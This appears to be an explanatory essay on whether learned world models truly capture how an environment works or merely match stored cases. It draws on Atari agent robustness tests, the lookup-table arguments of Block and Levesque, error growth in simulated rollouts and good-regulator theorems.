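# Do learned world models capture how a world works, or match the nearest training example?

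## What a learned world model is, and what the alternatives are

In machine learning, a world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes. Given a situation and an action, it estimates what follows. The environment may be a video game, a board game or a robot's surroundings, and the predictor is usually a neural network fitted to recorded examples. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that there is still no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is or what it should predict.

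The disagreement is partly about words and partly factual. A network may predict an environment well because it has captured how the environment works, or because its training covered so many cases that some stored case nearly always fits. The two kinds of network can make the same predictions, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### State, action, transition and rollout

Suppose a ball moves along a line of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a wall beyond each end. The ball has a position x and a velocity v, which is a whole number of cells per step between −3 and 3. At every step, a player pushes the ball left or right or leaves it alone. A push changes the velocity by one, up to the limit. The ball then moves v cells. If this would carry it past either end, it bounces at the last cell, travels the remaining distance in the opposite direction, and its velocity changes sign.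 For example, a ball at cell 9 with velocity 2 moves to cell 10 and back to cell 9, and its velocity becomes −2.

The state of an environment is the set of facts at one moment that, together with the next action, fix what can happen next. Here it is the pair (x, v), and the action is the push. The transition function T is the rule that takes a state and an action to the next state:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

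Where chance plays a part, T gives a probability for each possible next state instead of a single answer.

A camera pointed at the line records the ball's position but not its velocity. Suppose the ball starts at (6, 2) and nobody pushes it. Its states are (6, 2), (8, 2), (10, 2), (8, −2), (6, −2). The ball is at cell 8 twice, and the two pictures are identical, but it moves next to cell 10 the first time and to cell 6 the second. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no single observation reveals velocity. A network can solve this problem by keeping an internal summary that it updates with each frame, or by taking a series of past frames as input. Large video generators take the second approach furthest, in effect using the whole history of frames as their state.

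A rollout is a simulation made by repeatedly feeding a model's own predictions back in as input. Small errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model estimates the ball's velocity as 2.1 cells per step when it is 2, its predicted position is off by half a cell after five steps.

T also has parts. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a study of small puzzle games, describes a game's transition function as the combined effect of separate "mechanics", each of which pairs a condition with a change. The ball's world has three: pushes change velocity, velocity changes position, and walls reverse motion. The game program contains these rules separately, but a network trained on the game may not.

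### Networks trained to simulate, and networks that may simulate anyway

Some networks learn to be simulators by training on recordings to predict the next frame from past frames and actions. Onoda and colleagues' network reads the last three frames and actions and outputs a colour for every cell of the next frame. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, one of the larger models of this kind, turns text and image prompts into photorealistic scenes that a user can explore in real time.

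Other networks learn a different task and may form a model of the environment along the way. The standard example is a network that receives lists of moves from the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next, without ever receiving a picture of the board. Its designers did not build it to track the pieces, so researchers have to study the network to find out whether it does.

"World model" thus refers to a whole network in one usage and to something inside a network in the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the second sense and note that a network trained as a simulator need not contain a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes a related distinction between models for prediction and models for understanding. A video generator can produce realistic futures while failing to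 represent hidden state or cause and effect, and a system with an excellent compact state can still generate poor images.

World models also come in degrees. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help a user answer. For the solar system, a lookup table holds a fixed list of answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

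### Three ways to predict well

Suppose a network predicts the ball correctly on every recording anyone has checked. At least three hypotheses fit.

**A store of transitions.** The network might memorise transitions, which are records of a situation, an action and what followed, and consult the most similar one. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, engineers deliberately build such a store, called a "replay buffer", to reuse past transitions. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, treats these buffers as a kind of transition model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) shows that a buffer can be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model at the states and actions it contains, but returns nothing at any other state.

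The store needs a measure of similarity to cover new states. Nearest-neighbour prediction takes a distance d, finds the stored case i for which d((s, a), (sᵢ, aᵢ)) is smallest, and returns what followed in that case. The prediction can change with d even when the store stays the same. For example, the store might contain two cases with no push, in which (8, 2) led to (10, 2) and (9, 2) led to (9, −2). The new case is (8, 3), and the true outcome is a bounce to (9, −3). By straight-line distance on position and velocity, the nearest case is (8, 2), so the predictor returns a ball still heading for the wall. Similarity could instead be measured by time to impact, the number of steps before the ball reaches cell 10. This is two thirds of a step for the new ball, half a step for the ball at (9, 2), and a full step for the ball at (8, 2). The nearest case is now (9, 2), so the predictor gets the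 bounce and the position right and errs only in the speed. But choosing time to impact already takes a good idea of how the world works, so the claim that a network "merely" matches stored cases is not very informative unless it specifies the distance.

Pixel-wise distance, the obvious way to compare images, is a poor measure of how similar they are. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each of 50,000 small photographs, slid the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked up the nearest original by pixel-wise distance. The pictures looked almost unchanged, but in the paper's examples a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest match. A predictor that matched frames pixel by pixel would therefore be fragile, and failing to find a close pixel-wise match in the training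 data does not show that a network copies nothing.

The size of the pieces a predictor copies matters as much as its output's distance from the nearest training example. A predictor that copies whole images from a store of n can output only n images, while one that chooses a patch separately for each of k positions has up to nᵏ combinations. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show that something close to this happens in small image generators. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise in steps, and one that met its training objective perfectly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible predictor under two restrictions typical of convolutional networks: each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, and every location is treated the same way. This predictor produces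 mosaics of training patches, which can be far from any training image. After they calibrated one setting, their formula predicted the individual outputs of trained networks with a median r² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets. For networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, the median was about 0.77 on one dataset. Output that looks new is therefore weak evidence against copying, at least for convolutional networks without attention layers.

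**A large collection of local rules.** A local rule is a regularity that holds in a limited set of situations. For the ball, two such rules might be "at cell 9 or 10 with velocity 2, reverse" and "at cell 10 with velocity 1, reverse". Each rule covers more than one recorded case because it ignores where the ball came from, and enough of them can imitate a general law of bouncing. If the training recordings contain no ball faster than 2, no rule exists for a ball at cell 8 with velocity 3, so the prediction depends on which other rules are triggered.

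*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the Othello network, proposes this account. One of its candidate rules is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". The rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other side, and later layers of the network then correct the estimate. Mitchell describes a cruder failure in a system that had become skilled at the video game Breakout. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, apparently because its rules depended on pixel patterns in the original layout.

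In **one compact model whose parts are reused**, the network holds something equivalent to the rule for bouncing. If a ball at position x with velocity v would pass w, the last cell before a wall, it lands at 2w − (x + v) and reverses direction. This rule works for every speed and both walls. If someone moves the right-hand wall so that the last cell is 7 instead of 10, only w has to change.

All three can score perfectly on test cases from the same range as the training data (in-distribution cases). If their predictions differ, they do so on cases outside that range (out-of-distribution cases), such as a faster ball or a moved wall. Copying the closest training example in those cases, instead of following the underlying rule, is called case-based generalisation. The hypotheses overlap, though. A store of small patches that apply anywhere behaves much like a set of local rules, and a store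 with a very well-chosen distance measure can behave like a compact model. A single network can also fit more than one hypothesis, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics.

### A definition that looks inside

Li and colleagues propose a precise definition of when a network contains a world model. It starts from four spaces: the world W; the input data X, which an observation process α produces from the world; the internal activations Z at some stage of the network; and the output Y. The network computes f₁ from X to Z and then f₂ from Z to Y. The candidate model M is a simplified description of the world. The function φ₁ maps the world to this description, and g maps the activations to it.

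```
          f₁          f₂
     X ───────→ Z ───────→ Y
     ↑          │
   α │          │ g
     │          ↓
     W ───────→ M
          φ₁
```

The condition is that the diagram commutes, which means that both routes from W to M give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

For the ball, M could be its position and velocity. We can get these by measuring the real ball directly, or by filming it, running the film through part of the network and applying g to the activations. If the two results agree for every state of the world, the activations contain M. Near agreement is enough, since trained networks are rarely exact.

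As it stands, this condition is too easy to satisfy. An elaborate enough g could compute the ball's velocity by itself from almost any input, so Li and colleagues require both g and φ₁ to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. In practice, g is often a probe, a small and often linear classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. When the world is hard to describe mathematically, they suggest using a φ₁ that people can easily understand, such as a human label.

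Two more conditions cover cases where a successful probe shows little. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. With one bright ball on a dark line, for example, position is a weighted sum of pixel values, and away from the walls velocity is the difference between two such sums. A linear probe could read velocity from the raw frames, so its success inside the network wouldn't show that the network had computed velocity. A world model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function can read M from the output. A simulator has to draw the ball in the next frame, so we would expect to find the ball's next position in its late layers. For simulators, the interesting candidates are facts that no simple function can read from either the input or the output.

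M might also be present in the activations without affecting the output. Li and colleagues call a world model causal when it accounts for some aspect of the output. Researchers usually test this by changing the internal activations and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive text. A world model may also be local, meaning that it holds only for a subset of situations, and Li and colleagues speculate that general-purpose systems have local world models at best.

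### Adding actions

This definition covers the representation of states and deliberately leaves the effects of actions to later work. A companion condition for transitions comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. Let r take each state of the environment to the network's internal code for it, and let T̂ be the network's learned transition function on those codes. The model is faithful if, for every state s and action a,

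T̂(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a))

and if r never gives two different states the same code. The equation says that encoding and then predicting must agree with letting the world move and then encoding. Without the clause about distinct codes, a network that gave every state the same code would pass. The clause also catches a less silly failure. A network that encodes the ball's position but drops its velocity confuses (8, 2) with (8, −2), and no T̂ can then be right about both.

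Task success is a poor test of whether a world model captures how the world works. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three recent systems on simple control problems, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their internal rollouts diverged from what actually happened within a few steps. Probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions, and much less accurately when the network received only pixels.

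### Conceptual structure

Even a perfect transition function would not settle whether a model captures how the world works. If the ball's velocity stays between −3 and 3, its world has 11 positions, 7 velocities and 3 actions, so a table of 231 rows reproduces T without error and meets the faithfulness condition exactly. But nothing in the table represents a wall. If the right-hand wall moves so that the last cell is 7, 18 of the rows for the remaining cells become wrong, and each has to be corrected separately. Li and colleagues make the same point with tic-tac-toe, where a program could predict every board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

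"Conceptual structure" here means reusable internal parts that stand for objects, properties or rules and that combine correctly in new situations. Philosophers have required more than this before granting that anything has a concept, but this definition can be tested. If a network with such structure has learned to predict how a ball bounces off one wall, it should need little or no new data for a wall elsewhere, and altering whatever encodes velocity should change the predicted motion without moving the wall. Passing a test for a transition function shows only that the network is accurate over the states and actions tested. A network with conceptual structure can also fail such a test, because even with a general bounce rule it will misplace the ball if its estimate of the speed is wrong.

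## The argument from extended simulation

A network that plays a video game well may seem to have learned what the objects in the game are. In 2015, Google DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen and the score alone, played 29 of 49 games at or above human level. It estimates how much score will follow each possible action. *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (Kaj Sotala, 2015) noted that when DQN plays Space Invaders, it represents two situations as similar if it estimates similar scores for them, even if they look different. Sotala suggested that this amounts to a primitive space of concepts.

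This is a weak sense of "concept", because a network can group situations by expected score without representing a ship, a shield or a bullet. A human player would soon adapt if the ship fired downwards from the top of the screen, but DQN probably would not. One reply is that the network's concepts are real but unlike ours. People already know about ships and bullets when they play, whereas the network has only patterns of moving pixels, and the useful facts about those patterns may be the ship's coordinates, the height of the invaders and the aim of a shot. But a network that tracks such facts should still play well when someone moves or recolours an object without changing the rules, and researchers have tested this.

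### Players that fail when the game changes

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports the Breakout failure that Mitchell describes. An agent that had learned the game with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, averaged 0.6 points per game (standard deviation 20) after the researchers raised the paddle. The paper gives no score for this agent in the original game, so the exact size of the drop is unknown. A second agent, which also received labels for the shapes on the screen and for each part of the paddle, averaged 11.1. The researchers' own system averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 in the standard game.

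Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran tests of this kind on a larger scale by altering values in the games' memory. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields one or three pixels to the right. In Breakout, they coloured either the paddle and ball or all the bricks red. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores for agents trained only on the original games, using five learning methods.

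| | DQN | MDQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, original | 4,173 | 6,183 | 3,225 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Shields moved 1 pixel | 1,314 | 2,863 | 3,853 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| Shields moved 3 pixels | 475 | 820 | 1,037 | 1,158 | 8,252 |
| Breakout, original | 123 | 284 | 259 | 391 | 303 |
| Bricks red | 144 | 261 | 103 | 413 | 247 |
| Paddle and ball red | 4 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 76 |

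Turning the paddle and ball red ruined the play of four agents and reduced the score of the fifth, IMPALA, by three quarters. Shifting the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score by more than two thirds but made no clear difference to PPO's. IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network than DQN, kept 72 per cent of its score even after a three-pixel shift. Fragility therefore varies among networks that learn from pixels. People did much better. Blüml and colleagues let volunteers practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tested them on the original and on one altered version. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 altered games, which included the three-pixel shift and the red paddle and ball.

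Earlier training can even hinder later learning. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), agents that started from scratch on a Breakout screen with an added rectangle reliably passed 300 points. Agents that had already mastered ordinary Breakout struggled to pass 200 after the same amount of training on the altered screen.

All of these networks are players, and their failures do not carry over directly to simulators. Training rewards a player for actions that score, whatever information it used to choose them. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can use the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. When Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent while the ball was travelling towards the agent, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15. A simulator is less able to ignore the ball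 because its training penalises every frame that shows the ball in the wrong place.

### Early simulators of Atari games

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes some of the first simulators of this kind. For each game, the researchers recorded about 500,000 frames of play by a DQN agent that chose a random action 30 per cent of the time. One network predicted the next frame from the last four frames and the action. Another took one frame at a time and kept a running memory. When fed their own output, the networks made reasonable predictions for 30 to 500 steps, or about 2 to 33 seconds of play, depending on the game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the simulators correctly predicted that the chicken would leave the top of the screen after more than 250 steps and reappear at the bottom.

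Oh and colleagues also ran DQN inside the simulator, using only predicted frames. In three of the five games, it still scored much better than random play when the simulator ran for 100 steps between corrections from the real game. The network that simulated Seaquest, a submarine game, had also separated the player's submarine from everything else. When the researchers kept only the internal factors that varied most with the player's action, the network drew the submarine moving on a blank background. When they kept only the remaining factors, the other objects moved and the submarine stayed still. This is some evidence that the network had a reusable internal part, although that part may represent whatever the player controls rather than a submarine.

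The simulators also had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders, because a missing bullet changes so few pixels that training hardly penalises it. A simulator can therefore look accurate while omitting the objects that determine the outcome of the game.

### The argument and its premises

Later simulators run for minutes, and their success invites an inference from what a network can do to what it must contain. People make a similar inference about language models. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah, three prominent AI researchers, found it obvious that a small-scale model of reality must lie somewhere inside them. On the other side, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among those who attribute the success of these models to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training data. For simulators, the argument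 has five steps:

1. The network simulates its environment for a long time and responds correctly to whatever the player does.
2. The player can reach far more situations than the network could store or could have met in training (the counting premise).
3. A simulator that got transitions even slightly wrong would soon break down, because each prediction builds on the one before (the error premise).
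4. The network therefore does more than look up stored cases, and has captured regularities that hold across situations.
5. Regularities that are accurate and general enough for this must be built from parts that stand for the environment's objects and rules.

The first four steps are meant to show that the network has more than a static, oversimplified picture of its environment. The argument needs the fifth step to conclude that the network has conceptual structure, and the premises about counting and error don't refer to objects.

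### Can a table hold every situation?

The best-known discussion of this question, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party always answers sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. It answers each later remark the same way, using only conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, yet Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence.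 If so, a broad enough set of tests could expose a lookup table without anyone inspecting its internal workings.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, then supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because its purpose is to refute a definition of intelligence. This reply doesn't help someone who thinks an actual network works by lookup, because that network has to fit on a computer.

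Levesque's argument in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) centres on feasibility. Levesque imagines a person who cannot add sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person looks up each sum in Book A, which has an entry for every possible list. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A partial version would not help either. With 10²⁰ entries, close to the limit of storage when Levesque was writing, the chance that a random list is in the book is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

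Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The person adds the rightmost digits of the twenty numbers one at a time, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, even someone who doesn't realise that the symbols are numbers.

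For Levesque, the crucial difference is general competence, not the size of the table. Book B needs at most small changes to handle more numbers or longer ones, whereas Book A needs a new entry for every new list. A version of Book B with a 100-by-100 table can handle two columns at once, which is addition in base 100. Even a table with 10²⁰ entries for pairs of ten-digit numbers can serve as one step of a procedure for adding longer lists.

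A game simulator that has the current state does not need the history, so its transition table does not grow with the length of the rollout, although a longer game may visit more of the table's rows. Block's machine looks up each reply from everything said so far, so its store grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a simulator looked up a player's whole history of actions in the same way, with five actions and 20 frames a second, it would have to cover about 10²⁵¹⁶³ possible sequences for half an hour of play.

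Consider a game on a board of 8 by 8 cells, each in one of 4 colours, with 5 possible actions. Assume that the visible board is the whole state. There are 4⁶⁴ possible boards, so a complete table needs

5 × 4⁶⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁹ entries.

No computer can store that many. Even a trillion entries would cover fewer than one case in 10²⁷.

This is an upper limit, because many games never reach most of the boards that their colours allow. If the board always contains one player and three identical crates on otherwise empty cells, there are about 2.5 million arrangements and 12.7 million rows, which fit easily on a phone. Training data may be a tighter limit than storage in such a game. An hour of play at 20 frames a second supplies only 72,000 transitions, and a network cannot memorise a transition that is not in its training data. The counting premise therefore depends on the particular game and training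 set, and a large number of conceivable screens is not enough to establish it.

A store could also return the nearest board when it has no exact match. This may work well with one moving object. With several objects that move independently, the nearest board will probably match some and misplace others, so objects will jump from one frame to the next. A long rollout in which every object moves smoothly and responds to the player is therefore evidence against whole-board matching, even where an approximate match would look realistic.

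### A table of neighbourhoods

The count changes completely if the table stores pieces of boards. Suppose that the next colour of each cell depends only on the action and on the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. A block of nine cells has 4⁹ = 262,144 possible patterns, so the table needs

5 × 4⁹ = 1,310,720 entries.

Each entry is a single colour, which takes two bits, so the table occupies about 330 kilobytes. Cells at the edge have fewer neighbours and add another 87,040 entries. To predict a frame, the simulator looks up each cell separately and assembles the results. The network also needs less experience. Each frame contains 36 complete blocks, so an hour of play provides about 2.6 million local examples, though many will be repeats.

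Counting thus rules out a table of whole boards but not a table of neighbourhoods. The mosaics of Kamb and Ganguli showed that some image generators combine stored patches in much this way, and a game simulator could do the same with transitions. This weakens step 4 of the argument but does not refute it. A table of neighbourhoods is still a lookup table, but it captures something that holds across situations, because each entry applies to every board that contains its pattern.

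Predicting each cell from the 3-by-3 block around it works for some games but not others. Oh and colleagues criticised earlier work that predicted patches of Atari screens from the patches around them, arguing that neighbouring patches do not contain enough information. In Freeway, for example, when the chicken leaves the top of the screen, a cell at the bottom has to change colour although nothing near it has changed. An object that moves two cells per frame can also arrive from outside the block, and a single frame does not show which way an object is moving.

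A larger table could handle some of this, but its size grows quickly. If each entry covers the same block in two successive frames, the table needs 5 × 4¹⁸ entries, about 340 billion. For a single frame with blocks of 5 by 5 cells, it needs 5 × 4²⁵, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵. Exact lookup of neighbourhoods therefore becomes impractical as soon as a game's effects reach a few cells further or depend on a little more history. The predictor then has to ignore the details that don't matter in each case, and a stored pattern without those details is a local rule.

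The system that Kansky and colleagues built for Breakout receives a list of pixels, each labelled as part of a ball, paddle, brick or wall. To predict what a pixel will do next, it considers only that pixel and its neighbours within a fixed radius. It learns rules called schemas, each of which is a set of conditions, sometimes including an action. The system predicts a change if all the conditions of at least one schema hold. The learning procedure adds schemas one at a time, accepts only those that give no false alarms on the training data, and removes every unnecessary condition.

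A schema works wherever its conditions are met, so raising the paddle by a few pixels does not affect it. The system also transferred from a small version of Breakout to the full-sized one. Its success cannot be due to the labels alone, because the A3C agent that received similar labels still scored only 11.1 with the raised paddle. A3C learned a way of playing, while the schema system learned the game's dynamics and planned its moves from them, so this is not a comparison of two simulators. Still, the result shows that a collection of spatially local rules can pass the test that made people doubt whether networks have concepts of paddle and ball, so passing it is weak evidence for a single compact model of the game.

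### Would small errors ruin a long simulation?

The error premise is independent of how many cases there are to store. Call an error fatal if the game cannot recover from it, such as when the ball vanishes for good. Suppose that every frame has the same chance p of a fatal error and that errors are independent. Half an hour at 20 frames a second is 36,000 frames, so the chance of reaching the end is (1 − p)³⁶'⁰⁰⁰. For an even chance,

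p ≈ ln 2 / 36,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵,

or one fatal error in about 52,000 frames. By comparison, an even chance of surviving 100 frames allows about 7 fatal errors per thousand. If one wrong cell on the 8-by-8 board were enough to ruin the game, and errors in different cells were independent too, each cell could be wrong only about three times in ten million.

A crude approximation would not meet these figures in a varied game, but one successful half-hour does not show that a simulator meets them. A simulator with a fatal error rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times as high, would still get through half an hour about one time in twenty. The evidence is even weaker if developers choose the best of many recordings.

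It is also doubtful that errors are independent, because they tend to cluster in unfamiliar situations. If a network simulates everything correctly except one level, and half of all games reach that level, then half of its runs will succeed even though it gets every frame of that level wrong. A network can therefore have good average survival without having learned part of the environment at all, and a player who keeps to familiar places will see fewer failures than one who explores.

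Most errors are not immediately fatal, so it also matters whether small ones grow. Let e(t) be the distance between the simulated state and the true state after t steps under the same actions. Let ε be the largest error that the simulator adds in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the real dynamics can multiply the distance between two states in one step. The simulator starts step t from a state that is already wrong by e(t). The real dynamics would turn this into an error of at most L·e(t), and the simulator's own mistake adds at most ε. Hence

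e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

If the simulation starts from the true state and L is not 1, repeating this step gives

e(t) ≤ ε · (Lᵗ − 1) / (L − 1).

If ε is a hundredth of a cell and L = 1.1, the bound passes one cell after 26 frames. With the same ε and L = 1, the bound is εt, which reaches 360 cells after half an hour. The total error would only get that large if every error pointed in the same direction; random, independent errors would typically add up to about 2 cells. With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds ε / (1 − L), which is a tenth of a cell, however long the simulation runs.

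The error premise is persuasive only when L is 1 or more. When L is below 1, the environment's dynamics correct old errors. A ball rolling into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started. An error in a paddle's position disappears once the player holds the paddle against the edge of the screen. Starting each new life from a fixed position removes many errors at once, and rounding to whole cells removes any error smaller than half a cell. A simulator of such an environment can be slightly wrong in every frame and still run indefinitely.

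The effect of a small error can vary from place to place within the same game. Oh and colleagues describe a rollout in which the controlled object moved along a corridor towards a crossroads. Their network with a running memory placed the object one or two pixels off. When the player pressed up, the real object was at the crossroads and turned, but the simulated one was still in the corridor and kept going. Within a few steps, the predicted frames were entirely different from the real ones. L can be enormous near a junction, while a small error in the middle of a corridor may do no harm. A rollout that gets through many such junctions correctly is therefore better evidence of accurate transitions than one that spends the same time in an open corridor.

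A simulator may correct its own errors even if the environment does not. The recursion also holds if L is the factor by which the learned model stretches distances and ε is its largest one-step error when it starts from a true state. For nearest-neighbour prediction, L is 0 as long as the simulated and true states share the same nearest stored case, because both then lead to the same prediction. Every frame such a predictor returns is a real one, so its pictures never blur. We might therefore expect a store of cases to produce stable, sharp simulations, though they may show the wrong future. Training can also add stability. Oh and colleagues trained their networks first on one-step predictions, then on three and five steps of their own output, so that the networks would learn to limit compounding errors.

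A playable simulation also doesn't have to stay close to the real game. In Seaquest, new fish and divers appear at random. The simulators of Oh and colleagues produced new objects with realistic shapes and movements, but often not the ones that appeared in the recording. A human player would have no recording to compare with and would respond to whatever appeared. Half an hour of such play shows that the simulator stays within the range of plausible games and responds sensibly to actions. Showing that its transitions are correct requires comparing them with the real game under the same actions, allowing for the game's randomness.

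### Which hypotheses survive

Extended simulation is good evidence that a model isn't relying on stored whole situations if the game has many independently moving parts, the player acts freely, and the test games differ substantially from the training recordings. Under those conditions, neither exact lookup nor whole-frame matching can explain responses that stay correct over a long game. In a small world such as the ball's, which has 231 rows, a model could memorise every row, so no amount of play would rule out memorisation.

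A store of neighbourhoods, a collection of local rules and a compact model with reusable parts can all satisfy both premises. Each can reuse what it has learned in new arrangements of the board, and each can be accurate enough to run for a long time if the game's effects are local. The fifth step of the argument fails because long, accurate simulation does not require parts that stand for objects.

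A table of 3-by-3 neighbourhoods can arguably contain the rule of a game without having concepts of the things the rule governs. The table runs on a board of 100 by 100 cells without any new interior entries, much as the single-digit table of Book B works for numbers of any length. If Book B teaches a person to add, the neighbourhood table arguably contains the rule of the game, and Levesque's standard of general competence might therefore favour a more generous verdict on it. Block's example shows why concepts are a separate matter. He describes a machine that imitates a person by computing the path of every particle in the person's body. It could run for a decade with the same apparatus as for an hour, since it only has to solve the same equations again. Block thinks the machine arguably is not intelligent, and nothing in its equations is specifically about the person's beliefs or plans.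 Similarly, a neighbourhood table can move a paddle correctly across the screen without any entry that stands for a paddle.

In the original game, the table and a model that represents the paddle separately from its colour could both run perfectly for half an hour. They differ if a designer gives the paddle a fifth colour. The number of possible interior entries then rises from 1,310,720 to 9,765,625, and the table has no entry for any pattern that includes the new colour. The model only needs to learn that the paddle looks different.

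## What theorems about competent agents prove

Competence, like long simulation, can be used to argue that a network has captured how its environment works. Several theorems show that an agent that reliably achieves its goals must in some sense contain a model of its environment, however its designers built it. These theorems matter most for players, because simulators are already trained to predict transitions. The theorems define "model" differently, which explains much of the disagreement about them.

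### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result concerns regulators, which are devices or organisms that keep something under control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that produces an event s and a regulator that responds with r. Together, s and r fix an outcome z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, s covers what the bird and the gun do, r is what happens in the hunter's brain, and z is a hit or a miss. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

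H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives a single response r to each system event s, so r is a function h of s. To see why, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome was already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All its responses to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

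Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because of this function, h, and conclude that the brain must model its environment. The standard objection is that h is only a mapping from events to responses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h could assign the same action to every event. A commenter on John Wentworth's *fixing the good regulator theorem* gives the example of city streets that tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only some of the time, which makes the outcome less predictable, so a regulator that minimises entropy does nothing, yet counts as a model of the city under the theorem. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby never equated low entropy with a good result. That is true, but h could still be constant under a different measure of success.

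Wentworth's repair adds the requirement that the regulator compress its data about the system into a memory before it receives the input that determines which task it faces. If every difference in the system would change the best strategy, and the memory holds no more than the regulator needs, then the memory holds exactly what the data reveal about the system. It has to hold this much because the regulator could face many different tasks. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem instead concerns how an observer can interpret a successful regulator.

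### Recovering transitions from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by requiring that the agent be able to pursue many different goals in one environment. They define a "world model" as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with a bounded error. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose actions at random.

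A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal requires some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

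Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a sticky door with probability p, after which the door closes again. We can estimate p from the robot's choices alone, by giving it a goal with two alternatives:

- step left, then press the button m times and see the door open at most k times;
- step right, then press the button m times and see the door open more than k times.

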